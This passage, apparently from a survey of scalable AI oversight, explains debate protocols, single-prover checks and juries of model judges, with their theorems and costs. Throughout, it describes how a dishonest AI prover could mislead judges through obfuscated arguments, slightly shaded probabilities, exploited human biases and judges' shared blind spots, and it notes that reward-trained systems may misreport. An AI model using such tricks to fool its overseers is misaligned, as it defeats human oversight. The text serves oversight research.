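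However, an honest prover loses the debate if it makes one wrong prediction, even one that makes no difference to the conclusion. A prover that predicts human judgements with 99.9% accuracy has only a 14% chance of getting 2,000 independent predictions all right, and a good challenger will find any mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their model may attribute too much power to AI systems in this respect.

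### When people disagree about a step

People often disagree about whether a flaw is clear, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also treat human judgement as the answer of a randomly chosen person. A correct prediction is then a probability, such as a 75% chance that the person sees a clear flaw. The debate goes through the steps in order.

1. The prover states the probability that the answer to this step is "yes".
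2. The prover and the challenger each supply a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two and drop any whole number from the sum.
3. If the result is no larger than the stated probability, the answer is "yes", and otherwise it is "no". Later steps build on this answer.
4. The challenger may stop the debate and dispute the stated probability. The judge then puts the question to a sample of people. If the share who say "yes" is close enough to the prover's figure, the prover wins, and otherwise the challenger does.

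If nobody stops the debate, the last step gives the verdict.

The second step prevents either side from choosing the outcome. If the prover supplies 0.62 and the challenger 0.71, the sum is 1.33 and the result is 0.33, which means "yes" because it is below 0.75. As long as one number is random and the other debater has not seen it, the result is random too. Cross-examination ensures this, because each side gets its opponent's number from a separate copy of the opponent, which cannot communicate with the original.

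The joint draw also deals with Alice's 40 heads in a row, the problem that Irving and colleagues left open. Here she can only state a probability for each toss. If she states 50% for heads, the joint draw will almost certainly produce some tails. If she states much more, Bob stops the debate at that toss.

A prover could still shade every probability by an amount too small for the judge to detect. Over T steps, errors of about 1/T each can add up to a completely different result. The guarantee therefore covers only computations that are insensitive to small errors, and a Lipschitz condition makes this exact. Let M be the computation, x its input, O the true distribution of human answers and O′ any other distribution. M is K-Lipschitz if, for every O′,

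max over x of |P[M gives 1 using O] − P[M gives 1 using O′]| < K · max over z of |P[O(z) = 1] − P[O′(z) = 1]|

where z ranges over the questions that M might ask. In words, if no single probability is off by more than δ, the probability of the final answer is off by less than Kδ.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast two ways of summarising a survey: taking the average answer, and checking whether the number of "yes" answers is odd. If every person's probability of answering "yes" is off by 0.001, the expected average is off by at most 0.001. But suppose all 1,000 people are certain to answer "no", so the probability of an odd number of "yes" answers is zero. If each person instead has a 0.001 probability of answering "yes", that probability rises to 0.43. K is about 1 for the average and 1,000 for the odd-or-even question.

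The protocol sets its tolerance using a number d, which is 150K rounded up. The judge accepts a stated probability if it is within 1/(4d) of the estimate from the sample. An honest challenger will almost always stop the debate before the prover's error in any step reaches 1/d. Under the Lipschitz condition, smaller errors change the probability of the final answer by less than K/d, which is at most 1/150, even if a dishonest prover makes them at every step.

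### The cost to each party

The protocols require the following resources, ignoring constant factors. S is the amount of memory the computation uses, and l is the length of a question put to people.

| Protocol | Work for each honest debater | Work for the judge | Human judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bisection, without cross-examination | T log T | S log T | constant |
| Full argument, fixed judgements | T log T | l log T | constant |
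| Full argument, uncertain judgements | K² T log T | K² + l log T | K² |

The number of human judgements does not grow with the length of the argument, but it is large when those judgements are uncertain. The judge samples 192 d² ln 100 opinions, which for K = 1 means about 20 million people, whose answers must agree with the prover's figure to within 0.17 percentage points. The odd-or-even question requires a million times more. The debaters' work also grows with K², because an honest debater estimates each probability by repeatedly simulating human answers. In general, K can be as large as a multiple of T, and the protocol saves human effort only when K is much smaller than the square root of T.

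Even then, the theorem guarantees only that the honest side wins with a probability of at least 60%. Repeating the debate 101 times and taking the majority result raises this to about 98%.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed the proof to show how the required computation grows, and better constants may exist. They verified the main theorem with the proof assistant Lean. The Lean version has different constants. It also takes its random numbers from an outside source, so it does not cover the joint draw.

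People would answer questions only while the models are in training. Afterwards, the debate would still run, but users would trust the prover's answer unless the challenger objected. This safeguard would depend on the challenger having learned to object when it should.

The theorem also treats the distribution of human answers as the truth. If three-quarters of people see a flaw in a sound study, a prover who states 75% is correct by definition. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can work when human judgement is wrong on some questions.

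### Arguments too long to write

The largest drawback is that somebody has to write out the complete argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), a post about this work, explains why that may be impossible even when the AI system finds the problem easy. A model may have learned a shortcut from its training data that solves the problem in a few steps, none of which a person can check. An argument that people can check might be as long as the training data.

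An obvious remedy is to expand only what is in dispute. Suppose the model's own argument has 1,000 steps, and each would take 1,000 steps to explain to a person. The full argument would then have a million steps. If the prover instead writes the short version and expands only the one step the challenger picks, it writes 2,000 steps.

But this allows obfuscated arguments to return. Alice can divide the possible factors of RSA-2048 into 1,000 ranges and claim that none contains a factor. Bob has to pick a range before she explains anything, so he again has to guess. To be sure of catching her, he would have to examine every range, which would eliminate the saving.

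*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers letting Bob test whether Alice can answer such questions. He multiplies two primes of his own and asks a fresh copy of Alice about the product. If the copy claims that a range has no factor when Bob knows that it does, he can prove that she is bluffing. This test requires Bob to produce questions whose answers he knows and which Alice cannot distinguish from the real ones. The post describes a problem based on a cryptographic hash function for which Bob cannot feasibly produce even one such question, so the method does not work in general.

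*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by the UK AI Security Institute, lists solving the problem of obfuscated arguments as one of the conditions debate would have to meet before developers could rely on it to train AI systems towards the right objective. Prover-estimator debate is a later attempt to solve this problem.

### How little the judge has to read

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, return to debaters with unlimited computing power and ask how much of a debate the judge needs to read. They represent a yes-or-no question as a function f that gives the right answer for each n-bit input. The debate query complexity of f, written DQC(f), is the smallest number of bits the judge must read, from the input and the debate together, in a protocol where the honest side can always force the right verdict. The length of the debate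 does not count towards this number.

Their main theorem is

PSPACE/poly = { f : DQC(f) ≤ O(log n) }

PSPACE/poly is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial space when it also receives advice, a string of polynomial length fixed in advance for each input length. Debates of polynomial length can decide exactly these problems when the judge has such advice. The theorem therefore means that if a debate of this kind can settle a question, so can one in which the judge reads only a logarithmic number of bits.

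The proof uses cross-examination to make the judge's reasoning part of the debate. Suppose a judge who read the whole debate would reach a verdict by running a circuit with m gates, each combining two bits into one. After the original debate, Alice writes down the value of every gate. Bob then points to a gate whose value does not follow from its two inputs. If the final gate shows a verdict in his favour, he points to that instead.

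The judge reads Bob's pointer, which takes log₂ m bits, and then three more: the value of the gate and its two inputs. If the circuit would have ruled for Alice, she can write down the true values and Bob has nothing to point to. If it would have ruled for Bob, Alice must either write down that verdict or falsify a gate. This gives

DQC(f) ≤ log₂ m + 3

A judging circuit of size 2^30 has just over a billion gates. Bob's pointer takes 30 bits, so the judge reads 33 bits in all. Doubling the circuit's size adds one bit.

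The lemma gives one direction of the theorem. Every problem in PSPACE has a debate with a judging circuit of polynomial size n^c, so the judge reads at most c · log₂ n + 3 bits. For the other direction, a judge who reads a · log₂ n bits can read fewer than n^a places in total across all possible answers. The debaters can drop every round that the judge would never read, which leaves a debate of polynomial length. The judge's reading plan also fits in a table of polynomial size, which serves as the advice.

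The same count gives a lower bound of log₂ n queries when the answer can depend on any of the n input bits, because the judge must be able to reach all of them. Allowing the judge to make random choices and err in a third of cases reduces this bound by at most about three queries.

For an input of a million bits, the lower bound is 20 queries, and the upper bound rises with the size of the judging circuit, from 23 for about a million gates to 43 for a trillion. *Debate is efficient with your time* gives a figure of around 20 however complex the problem, which is too optimistic in general. Even 43 queries is very few, but each query in the theorem reads only one bit, whereas a person ruling on a step of an argument may need to think for an hour.

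The lemma also requires Alice to know the judge's circuit and to write out the value of every gate. We have no such circuit for a human judge, and if the judge is a large language model, neither side could easily write out its workings. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list opaque judges among their open problems, along with debaters who have limited computing power. So it is unknown whether the logarithmic bound holds under the limits on computing power that motivated doubly-efficient debate.

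All of these theorems concern the verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) points out that a correct verdict does not limit what else the transcript conveys to the judge.

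## Proofs for debates that break a claim into parts

In doubly-efficient debate, the prover writes out the complete argument, so no fault can be hidden in an unexpanded part. Later protocols again let the prover expand one part at a time. They deal with obfuscated arguments by giving the opponent a task that doesn't require finding the false part.

### Estimating where the fault might be

In the prover-estimator debate of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Alice, the prover, splits her claim into parts. Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability of each part, and Alice has to find a mistake in his estimates.

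1. Alice answers the question, and Bob states the probability that the answer is "yes". Alice receives a small reward, which is larger on average the more probable Bob thinks her answer is.
2. Alice says whether Bob's latest figure is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into parts. An agreed rule derives the answer to the claim from the answers to the parts.
3. Bob states how probable each combination of answers to the parts is.
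4. The judge works out what these figures imply about the claim. If the result differs from Bob's earlier figure in the direction Alice named, she gains in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she loses.
5. Alice picks one part, which becomes the new claim, and the debate returns to step 2 with higher stakes.
6. After the last split, a person rules on the part that Alice picked. She gains or loses according to how far Bob's figure was from the ruling.

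Whatever Alice gains, Bob loses.

Suppose Alice falsely claims that RSA-2048 is prime. Bob runs the fast test and gives her claim a probability of practically zero. Alice splits the possible factors into two ranges, chosen so that neither side knows which contains the smaller factor, and claims that neither range contains a factor. Bob replies that exactly one of these two claims is false and that each has a 50% chance of being the false one. His probabilities are consistent, so Alice gains nothing in step 4. She then has to pick a range and say whether 50% is too high or too low, and she can only guess.

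If they continue down to single candidates, Bob puts the chance that any one of them is the factor at about one in 2^1024. Alice can show that her candidate does not divide the number, but she gains only about that much. She cannot find the factor either, so she gains almost nothing from Bob's inability to find it, which made him lose under the older rules.

Alice would win if she had made the number herself by multiplying two primes, because she would know which range was empty and could say that Bob's 50% was too low. A reader of Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a post introducing the protocol, asked about such cases. Irving answered that the theory assumes both sides can use the same heuristics, as two copies of one model could. He thinks Alice should be unable to hide things from a similar Bob who can read her thoughts or her context, but he expects the protocol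 to fail if Alice is a stronger or very different model.

Bob also needs good estimates when the argument is less symmetrical than this one. The proof constructs them by repeated correction, starting from the assumption that all combinations of answers are equally likely. Whenever Alice has a test that can tell Bob's estimates from the truth on average, he adjusts them to defeat it, until none of her tests can. A standard theorem limits the number of corrections to a few thousand for two parts and a margin of 0.1. The final version of Bob reuses Alice's own tests, so his computation is a multiple of hers and does not depend on how hard the parts are to solve.

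Nobody can carry out this construction, because each correction requires the true answers. It proves only that a suitable Bob of limited size exists, and training would still have to find him. The bound on Bob's size also grows as q · 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts in each split. The factor 2^(3q) is about 33,000 when q is 5 and about a billion when q is 10, so Alice can split a claim into only a few parts at a time.

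### What stability requires

An honest Alice faces a different danger, which is that Bob understates the probability of a true claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues can protect her only if her argument is stable. Let z be the true answers to the parts, M the rule that combines them, and z′ a set of answers drawn at random according to Bob's figures. The argument is ρ-stable at this split if, for every ε above zero,

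P[z′ᵢ ≠ zᵢ] ≤ ε for every part i  implies  P[M(z′) ≠ M(z)] ≤ ρ · ε

If Bob's figure for each part is off by at most ε, the figure they imply for the whole claim is off by at most ρε. The stakes in the debate also rise by a factor of ρ each round.

Suppose ρ is 4 and Alice truthfully claims that a drug works. Bob says the probability is 60%, which is 40 percentage points too low. If he wants his figures for the parts to fit this, at least one must be off by 10 points or more. Alice challenges that part at four times the previous stakes, so a 10-point error now carries the same penalty as a 40-point error did before. Bob can go on shrinking his error, but the rising stakes cancel the benefit, and eventually a person's ruling penalizes him. His lie reduced Alice's reward at the start, but the stakes there are only a quarter of those in the first round, so he loses overall.

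Suppose that Alice's true claim depends on 100 parts all being true. Bob says that exactly one is false and gives each a 99% chance of being true. These figures are consistent with a zero probability for the whole claim, yet each is off by only one percentage point. The stakes have risen fourfold while his error has shrunk a hundredfold, so Alice does badly even though everything she said was true.

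An honest Bob would give the same figures if Alice had hidden one fault among the 100 parts and neither of them could find it. Because the figures match, the protocol can't distinguish the two cases and gives Alice little reward in both. Instability therefore weakens completeness, since some true claims fail, but it does not help false claims succeed. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove soundness without assuming stability.

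Raising ρ to 100 would allow Alice's argument, but the reward for honesty would almost vanish. In a debate with d levels of splitting, an Alice who answers every part correctly and argues stably can expect at least 1/ρ^(d+1). Against a good Bob, no Alice can average more than

P[her answer is right] / ρ^(d+1) + η

where a smaller η requires a larger Bob. With five levels, the reward for honesty is 1/4,096 if ρ is 4, and one in a trillion if ρ is 100. Even with ρ at 4, the gap between an Alice who is always right and one who is right 90% of the time is only about 0.000024. Since Bob's size grows as 1/η², a margin that fine adds a factor of more than a billion to the bound on his size. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe his effort as comparable to Alice's, which is true of how it scales, but their formula allows him very large constants.

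### The error in the first version

Brown-Cohen and colleagues defined stability incorrectly in their first preprint (June 2025), so the main theorem was wrong. Their definition used conditional probabilities (the probability of each part given the answers to earlier parts). The corrected version of July 2026 uses marginal probabilities (the overall probability of each part), as in the definition above.

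Bob's marginal and conditional errors can differ greatly when his errors are correlated. Suppose ten studies all support a drug, but Bob puts a 90% chance on all ten supporting it and a 10% chance on none doing so. His marginal probability for each study is off by 10 points. But his probability that the second study supports the drug, given that the first does not, is zero, which is off by 100 points. Alice can take only one study into the next round, where she faces an error of 10 points. A definition that limits conditional errors does not cover Bob's estimate, so it cannot protect Alice against it.

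Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error, corrected it and became co-authors. By then the theorem had been public for a year. The error was in the condition that the theorem's usefulness depends on.

### A guarantee on average

Bob's winning strategy depends on how Alice plays. The theorem therefore describes a game in which Alice, the leader, commits to a strategy, and Bob, the follower, learns it and chooses his best reply. The result is a Stackelberg equilibrium if Alice has picked the strategy that earns her the most after Bob's reply. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that in every such equilibrium, even an approximate one, Alice answers more than a 1 − 5ε fraction of the questions correctly.

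For ε = 1%, that means more than 95% of the questions. However, this theorem also requires that, on nearly every question, Alice can solve all the parts and her argument is stable. Each condition may fail with probability at most ε/ρ^(d+1), which is about one in 400,000 for ρ = 4 and five levels.

The guarantee also holds only on average over the questions that come up. On a particular question, Bob's estimate may be poor and Alice may gain by lying. This matters less in training, where the average reward shapes the model, than when someone has to rely on a single verdict. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also recommend that training follow the order of the game, with several updates to Bob for each update to Alice, so that she always learns against a nearly optimal reply.

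### Barnes's objection

Beth Barnes, who ran the physics debates with Christiano, praised the technical work but argued that it should not much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She had always seen the difficulty as one of completeness. A judge can stay safe by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated, but Barnes and Christiano had asked how to accept the honest arguments that look the same. She thought the new protocol did not solve their original examples. She also called the paper's title, which refers to avoiding obfuscation, a bit misleading and expected the authors to change it, but the corrected version has the same title.

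Irving agreed with her, and the post had already acknowledged that nobody knew whether most questions have stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and Irving prove that a stable argument exists when enough independent pieces of evidence support the truth. Their method, which goes back to von Neumann, combines the evidence by majority votes. But a judge who sees three pieces of evidence may not be able to tell whether they are independent. Jacob Pfau suggested a hard test case, in which the debaters have read a textbook proof, the judge has not, and the question is whether the proof uses a certain theorem. The debaters would have to argue from what makes a proof natural, and it is unclear what would count as independent evidence for that.

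Barnes sees two ways debate might still work. Obfuscation may be rare in practice, for example because honest debaters can usually find a compact and stable argument. She allows that the honest side in her experiments may have missed such arguments by relying too little on independent lines of evidence. Or someone might design a protocol that detects whether the debaters would know where a fault lay if there were one. This would allow long, delicate arguments from debaters who understand them. Irving thinks that experiments since 2020 have been too small to detect obfuscation, so they offer little guidance on how common it is.

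### Choosing a part at random

Chen, Li and Xun later developed a simpler protocol with Brown-Cohen, described in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). It handles the same class of stable arguments, but Bob no longer estimates anything. Alice states an answer for every part. Bob either shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to mistakes in the parts, and she loses at once, or picks a part at random for the next round. A person rules on the part that remains at the end.

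The measure of sensitivity comes from the study of how many questions an algorithm must ask. Some sets of mistakes in Alice's answers would overturn her conclusion, and each of these is called a sensitive block. Bob gives every part i a weight tᵢ so that the weights in each sensitive block add up to at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest total weight with which he can do this:

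ρ = min Σᵢ tᵢ, where tᵢ ≥ 0 for every part i and Σ_{i in B} tᵢ ≥ 1 for every sensitive block B

Bob then picks each part with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, her false answers form a sensitive block, whose weight is at least 1. Since the total weight is ρ, Bob picks a false part with probability at least 1/ρ, even if he doesn't know which parts are false. Li and colleagues show that this quantity equals the smallest ρ for which an argument is ρ-stable.

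Suppose Alice claims that 66 of the 99 published papers on a question support her, which would give her a majority. If the majority is in fact against her, at least 17 of those 66 claims must be false. Bob gives each claim a weight of 1/17, for a total of about 3.9, and picks one at random. His chance of picking a false one is at least 17/66, or about 1 in 4. If Alice claims only 50 supporting papers, a single false claim overturns her majority, so Bob has to give all 50 a weight of 1 and the sensitivity is 50. If the limit on sensitivity is 4, she loses the debate without anyone reading a paper. If she claims that all 99 parts hold and her conclusion needs every one of them, the sensitivity is 99.

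With a sensitivity of ρ at each of d levels, one debate catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ^d. For ρ = 4 and five levels, this is 1/4^5, or 1 in 1,024. Repeating the debate about 4,700 times gives a 99% chance of catching Alice. A complete search of her argument, with each claim split into 99 parts, would cover 99^5 (roughly 9.5 billion) final parts, which is about two million times as much work. Prover-estimator debate could not handle 99-way splits, because the factor 2^(3q) in the bound on Bob's size would be about 10^89.

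The saving depends on the kind of argument. If Alice splits a computation of a million steps in half 20 times and both halves must be right each time, the sensitivity is 2 at every level. The chance of catching her is then one in 2^20, or about one in a million, which is no better than checking a random step. A mathematical proof in which every step matters has the same structure. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking such claims with proof software and keeping debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

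Li and colleagues prove that honesty is a dominant strategy for both sides, which is a stronger guarantee than the one for prover-estimator debate. If Alice's claim is true and her argument is within the limit, she always wins by answering every part correctly, whatever Bob does. An honest Bob has his chance of catching a false claim whatever Alice does. The guarantee covers the worst case, so it applies to each question separately. Bob needs to know the structure of Alice's argument but not her strategy.

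Requiring perfect answers is demanding when the debate runs thousands of times. If Alice, or the person ruling on the last part, is wrong about one final part in 10,000, an honest Alice has more than a one in three chance of losing at least one of 4,700 debates. The judge could allow for this by looking at how often she loses, but would need more debates to tell a low rate of honest mistakes from a lie.

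### The limit for any protocol of this kind

Li and colleagues also show that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box, which the parties can question without seeing how it reaches its answers. Suppose that every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ and that the final parts are all different questions. Suppose also that Bob is honest, and that he and the judge can see Alice's entire argument and consult human judgement m times in total. Then there is some set of final parts whose answers, if changed, would overturn the conclusion, but Bob and the judge have a chance of at most m/ρ^d of looking at any of them. If human judgement were different on just those parts, they would probably not notice that the right verdict had changed.

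To be right at least 90% of the time in either situation, they need m to be at least 0.8 · ρ^d, which is about 820 questions in the example with ρ = 4 and five levels. m includes the questions on which Bob consults human judgement himself. Doubly-efficient debate puts only one question to the judge, but the bound still applies because its debaters have to work through all q^d final parts.

The bound applies to each argument individually, so a cleverer way of choosing parts would not help. In *AI safety via debate*, Bob avoids the bound because he has enough computing power to know which part is false. Li and colleagues consider two other ways to avoid it. A protocol might use the fact that Bob can solve the same problems as Alice and that her computing power is also limited, an idea close to Barnes's second hope. Or it might drop the black-box assumption, as the classical theorems about single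 provers do, but they find it implausible that anyone could "read the code" of human judgement.

### Doing without the opponent

In *How to Avoid Debate* (ICML 2026), Chen, Kalai and Xi question whether adding a second AI system justifies the assumptions it requires. Debate needs two equally capable models with a real incentive to oppose each other, and one of them must be truthful. They worry most about the truthfulness assumption, because it depends on lies being harder to tell than to refute. Their protocols use one prover and a judge, so the prover has no opponent to collude with.

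Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-prover protocol works for every computation that consults human judgement. If the result depends on every answer being right, as in the odd-or-even question, the judge has to check every answer. Chen and colleagues therefore look for extra structure, either in the computation or in the source it consults.

A computation is ε-robust if its result stays the same when up to a share ε of the answers it receives are wrong. For such computations, their cheapest protocol has three steps:

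1. The prover runs the computation, lists every question it put to human judgement with the answer, and sends the judge a hash of the list.
2. The prover gives a short cryptographic proof that it knows a list with this hash and that the computation reaches the claimed result with the answers on the list.
3. The judge picks 2/ε entries at random, has the prover reveal them, and puts the same questions to people. One wrong answer is enough for rejection.

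If the conclusion of the earlier review of 2,000 studies on caffeine and learning still holds with up to 100 wrong judgements, then ε is 5% and the judge checks 40 entries. If more than 100 are wrong, the chance that all 40 pass is less than 13%, and further checks reduce it. The number of checks would be the same for two million studies with the same ε. A prover that predicts human judgements with 99.9% accuracy would pass 40 checks about 96% of the time, whereas in doubly-efficient debate it had only a 14% chance of leaving a good challenger nothing to attack.

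If the source of answers is a polynomial of low degree, one question is enough. The prover encodes its lists of questions and answers as two polynomials and commits to them. The judge then picks a random point and checks that the source's answer there matches the one the prover's polynomials predict. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at very few points, so a false list almost certainly fails. The random point will hardly ever correspond to a real question, so a person could not answer it. A database could serve as the source, because a standard method extends any database to such a polynomial, but somebody would first have to compute the extension from all the entries.

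The table leaves out logarithmic factors in the number of questions. L is the number of layers of questions when later ones depend on earlier answers.

| Structure | Prover the judge can withstand | Questions to the source | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust computation | unlimited computing power | L/ε | grows with L and with the depth of the computation |
| Robust computation | limited computing power | 1/ε | constant |
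| Low-degree source | limited computing power | 1 | logarithmic in the length of the input |

The two protocols that need fewer resources rely on cryptographic assumptions. In all three, the judge must have a description of the computation in advance and lack only the resources to run it. Chen and colleagues leave open how to check tasks that nobody knows how to specify, which is a serious gap in AI oversight. In Li and colleagues' protocol, by contrast, Alice can decide how to break down the claim as she goes, and people only have to agree on the rule that combines the parts.

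The two approaches nevertheless favor similar arguments. Li and colleagues point out that if a single step that combines answers is ε-robust, its sensitivity is at most about 1/ε, or 20 in the caffeine example. Nobody has yet measured how many real oversight tasks are robust enough. Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks robust enough by rephrasing questions or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This would remove occasional mistakes but not errors that most people share.

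### When people judge wrongly

Like doubly-efficient debate, these single-prover protocols treat human judgements as correct by definition. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) instead analyses a person who questions one model and may make mistakes while checking its answers. The person accepts the claim after enough successful checks and rejects it at the first failure.

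Zhang and colleagues give the example of a model's claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. If the schedule must meet 100 requirements and violates one, a random check has a 1% chance of finding the violation. The person then needs 299 checks to bring the risk of accepting the schedule below 5%. But if the person wrongly reports a violation in one check out of 100, a perfect schedule also has only a 5% chance of passing all 299. With such errors, adding checks makes true claims less likely to pass as well as false ones. A review can keep the risks of accepting a false claim and rejecting a true one both low only if each check exposes faults much more often than the person makes mistakes. Zhang and colleagues tested their scheme only with language models in both roles. Answers accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others.

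Shared human biases are more dangerous than slips, because the prover, Alice, can choose parts that exploit them. Charlie Steiner raised this in a comment on the post by Brown-Cohen and Irving. If people always find pleasant claims probable and unpleasant ones improbable, Alice can phrase her parts accordingly. Bob then has to contradict either the people's ruling or his own earlier figures, and he loses either way. Irving replied that debate is a shortcut for a much larger evaluation in which people would judge every part. Biases that would make the full evaluation go wrong will therefore affect the shortcut in the same way.

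UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* considers how a stronger protocol could partly offset some of these errors. One case that worries Irving is the supervision of AI systems that do safety research. Many organisations plan to use methods like debate for this, and people love to be optimistic that a new safety scheme will work.

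## Evaluators checked against each other

Asking several judges instead of one reduces random error, which UK AISI calls noise. It reduces systematic error only if the judges make different mistakes.

### What independent votes can achieve

The Marquis de Condorcet published the basic result in 1785. Suppose an odd number n of judges vote on a yes-or-no question, each is right with probability p, and their errors are independent. The majority is then right with probability

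P = Σ C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges from n. If p is above one half, P approaches 1 as n grows, and if p is below one half, P approaches 0.

If seven judges are each right 65% of the time and their errors are independent, exactly four are right 26.8% of the time, five 29.8%, six 18.5% and all seven 4.9%. The majority is therefore right 80% of the time. With 101 such judges, it would be right 99.9% of the time. But if the judges all make the same errors, the majority is right 65% of the time, however many judges there are.

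Real panels fall somewhere between full independence and complete correlation. Suppose that on half of the questions all seven judges follow the same cue, which is right 65% of the time, and on the other half they judge independently, each with 65% accuracy. The majority is then right 72.5% of the time, and adding judges cannot raise this above 82.5%. Agreement also becomes misleading. Divided votes occur only when the judges are independent, and the majority in those votes is right 79% of the time. Unanimous votes, most of which come from the shared cue, are right only 67% of the time.

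According to the Talmud, the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Judaism, acquitted any defendant whom every judge had voted to convict. *When consensus acquits* argues that the same logic applies wherever a panel judges collectively and somebody could capture it. Standard jury theory excludes this possibility by assuming that votes are independent and informative, so more votes to convict always mean stronger evidence of guilt.

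### How independent model judges are

People who assemble panels of language models hope that models from different companies will make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families. Each model classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their majority label counted as correct.

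The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. By the formula for correlated votes, the nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would be expected to produce fewer than one such case. On two other sentence collections, the best single model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voting, even when they used the right answers.

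Unanimity was still evidence of a correct answer in these tests, unlike in the example with the shared cue. When all nine models gave the same answer, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with about 63% for the remaining pairs. But equally accurate judges whose errors were independent would have been right 99.99% of the time when unanimous. A third of the pairs were those that people disagreed about most, so some of the models' shared errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences.

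*SLMJury* (2026) reports an even smaller benefit when juries judge whether answers are correct. The best of ten three-model juries scored 89.61%, 0.06 points above the best single judge, and used three times as much compute. The strongest judges shared most of their mistakes.

Repeated votes from one model add even less. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, asked the same model for several verdicts, using settings that made its answers vary. On a set of comparisons chosen to be difficult, the correlation between a model's errors was 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax models. At the midpoints of these ranges, five votes count as about 1.04 independent votes for Qwen3 and 1.3 for MiniMax.

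The smallest Qwen3 model scored 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. This series is a weak test of juries because a judge who is right less than half the time should not gain from voting. Five independent votes at 46.3% would have produced a correct majority only 43% of the time. The predictions for all juries of this kind are stronger evidence. Predictions that assumed independence were typically off by 7.8 percentage points, while a formula that used the measured correlation was off by 0.8 on the same comparisons. Juries drawn from different model families also did worse than independence would predict.

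Letting the judges discuss their verdicts is not a reliable remedy. In *SLMJury*, no group that held a discussion did better than its strongest member working alone. Yang and colleagues had Qwen3-4B and GLM-5.1 exchange rebuttals, and the pair's accuracy rose by 24 points to 89.7%. GLM-5.1 scores 90.0% alone, so the weaker judge may have adopted the stronger one's answers. The software also counted an unreadable first verdict as a vote for answer A and did not record how often this happened, so Yang and colleagues do not attribute the gain to discussion.

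### What a divided vote tells the user

A user who consults several AI advisers sees how they vote but not which answer is right. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate how often the user will see a split, meaning at least two votes for each answer. Their analysis is purely mathematical and assumes independent advisers of equal accuracy. With 20 advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, yet the user sees a split on 61% of questions.

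As the panel grows, a correct majority and a visible split both become nearly certain, and p, each adviser's accuracy, determines which does so faster. Each added adviser multiplies the chance of a wrong majority by roughly 2√(p(1 − p)), and the chance of a nearly unanimous vote by roughly p. These factors are equal when 4(1 − p) = p, or p = 80%. Below that accuracy, a split eventually becomes more likely than a correct majority. This first happens with 14 advisers at an accuracy of 70%, and with six at 60%.

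A split vote is therefore no sign that the panel has failed, although a narrow one should lower the user's confidence. Fourteen advisers who are each right 70% of the time produce a correct majority 93.8% of the time. After an 8 to 6 vote, the majority has an 84.5% chance of being right, the same as after a 2 to 0 vote, because opposing votes cancel out.

Sasahara and colleagues propose comparing the number of splits among advisers with the number that independent advisers would produce, after allowing for easy questions and unequal accuracy. Fewer splits than expected would suggest that the advisers depend on each other. In Kohli's main test, all nine models agreed on 319 of the 1,000 pairs. If nine independent judges were each right 68% of the time on every pair, they would all agree on the right answer for only about 31. Easy pairs explain part of this difference, but in Kohli's tests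 they accounted for little of the overall correlation.

### Juries and a prover who chooses the argument

Condorcet's judges vote on questions that nobody has selected to mislead them, but the prover in a debate chooses what to argue and can look for the judge's blind spot. Voudouris, Witte and Akata address this problem in *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols*, a call for solutions from June 2026. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) cite that call on the benefits and vulnerabilities of juries in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*.

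A jury is harder to fool when its judges have different blind spots. Suppose each of seven judges wrongly accepts 5% of false claims, and the prover knows which ones. If the judges' blind spots are unrelated, only about one false claim in 5,000 will fool a majority. If they all have the same blind spot, one in 20 will. Even when the blind spots are unrelated, a prover who can try tens of thousands of false claims will probably find one that works.

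A large jury can amplify a weakness that most people share. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, 369 people each read one debate between language models about a detective story. Tricks such as jargon and padding shifted the verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them. Suppose 55% of people would pick the right side in a plain debate, but only 46.4% would if the wrong side used such a trick. The majority of 101 people voting separately would be right 84% of the time without the trick and 23% of the time with it. The votes are independent in both cases, but the trick lowers the average juror's chance of being right below one half. Condorcet's theorem then implies that adding jurors makes the majority more likely to be wrong, so diversity helps only if enough jurors resist the trick.

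### Why payment for agreement fails

Majority voting also assumes that judges report what they think. Paid reviewers may prefer to save effort, and an AI system trained on rewards may report whatever earns the most reward. If nobody knows the right answers, the organiser can only base rewards on how the reports compare with each other.

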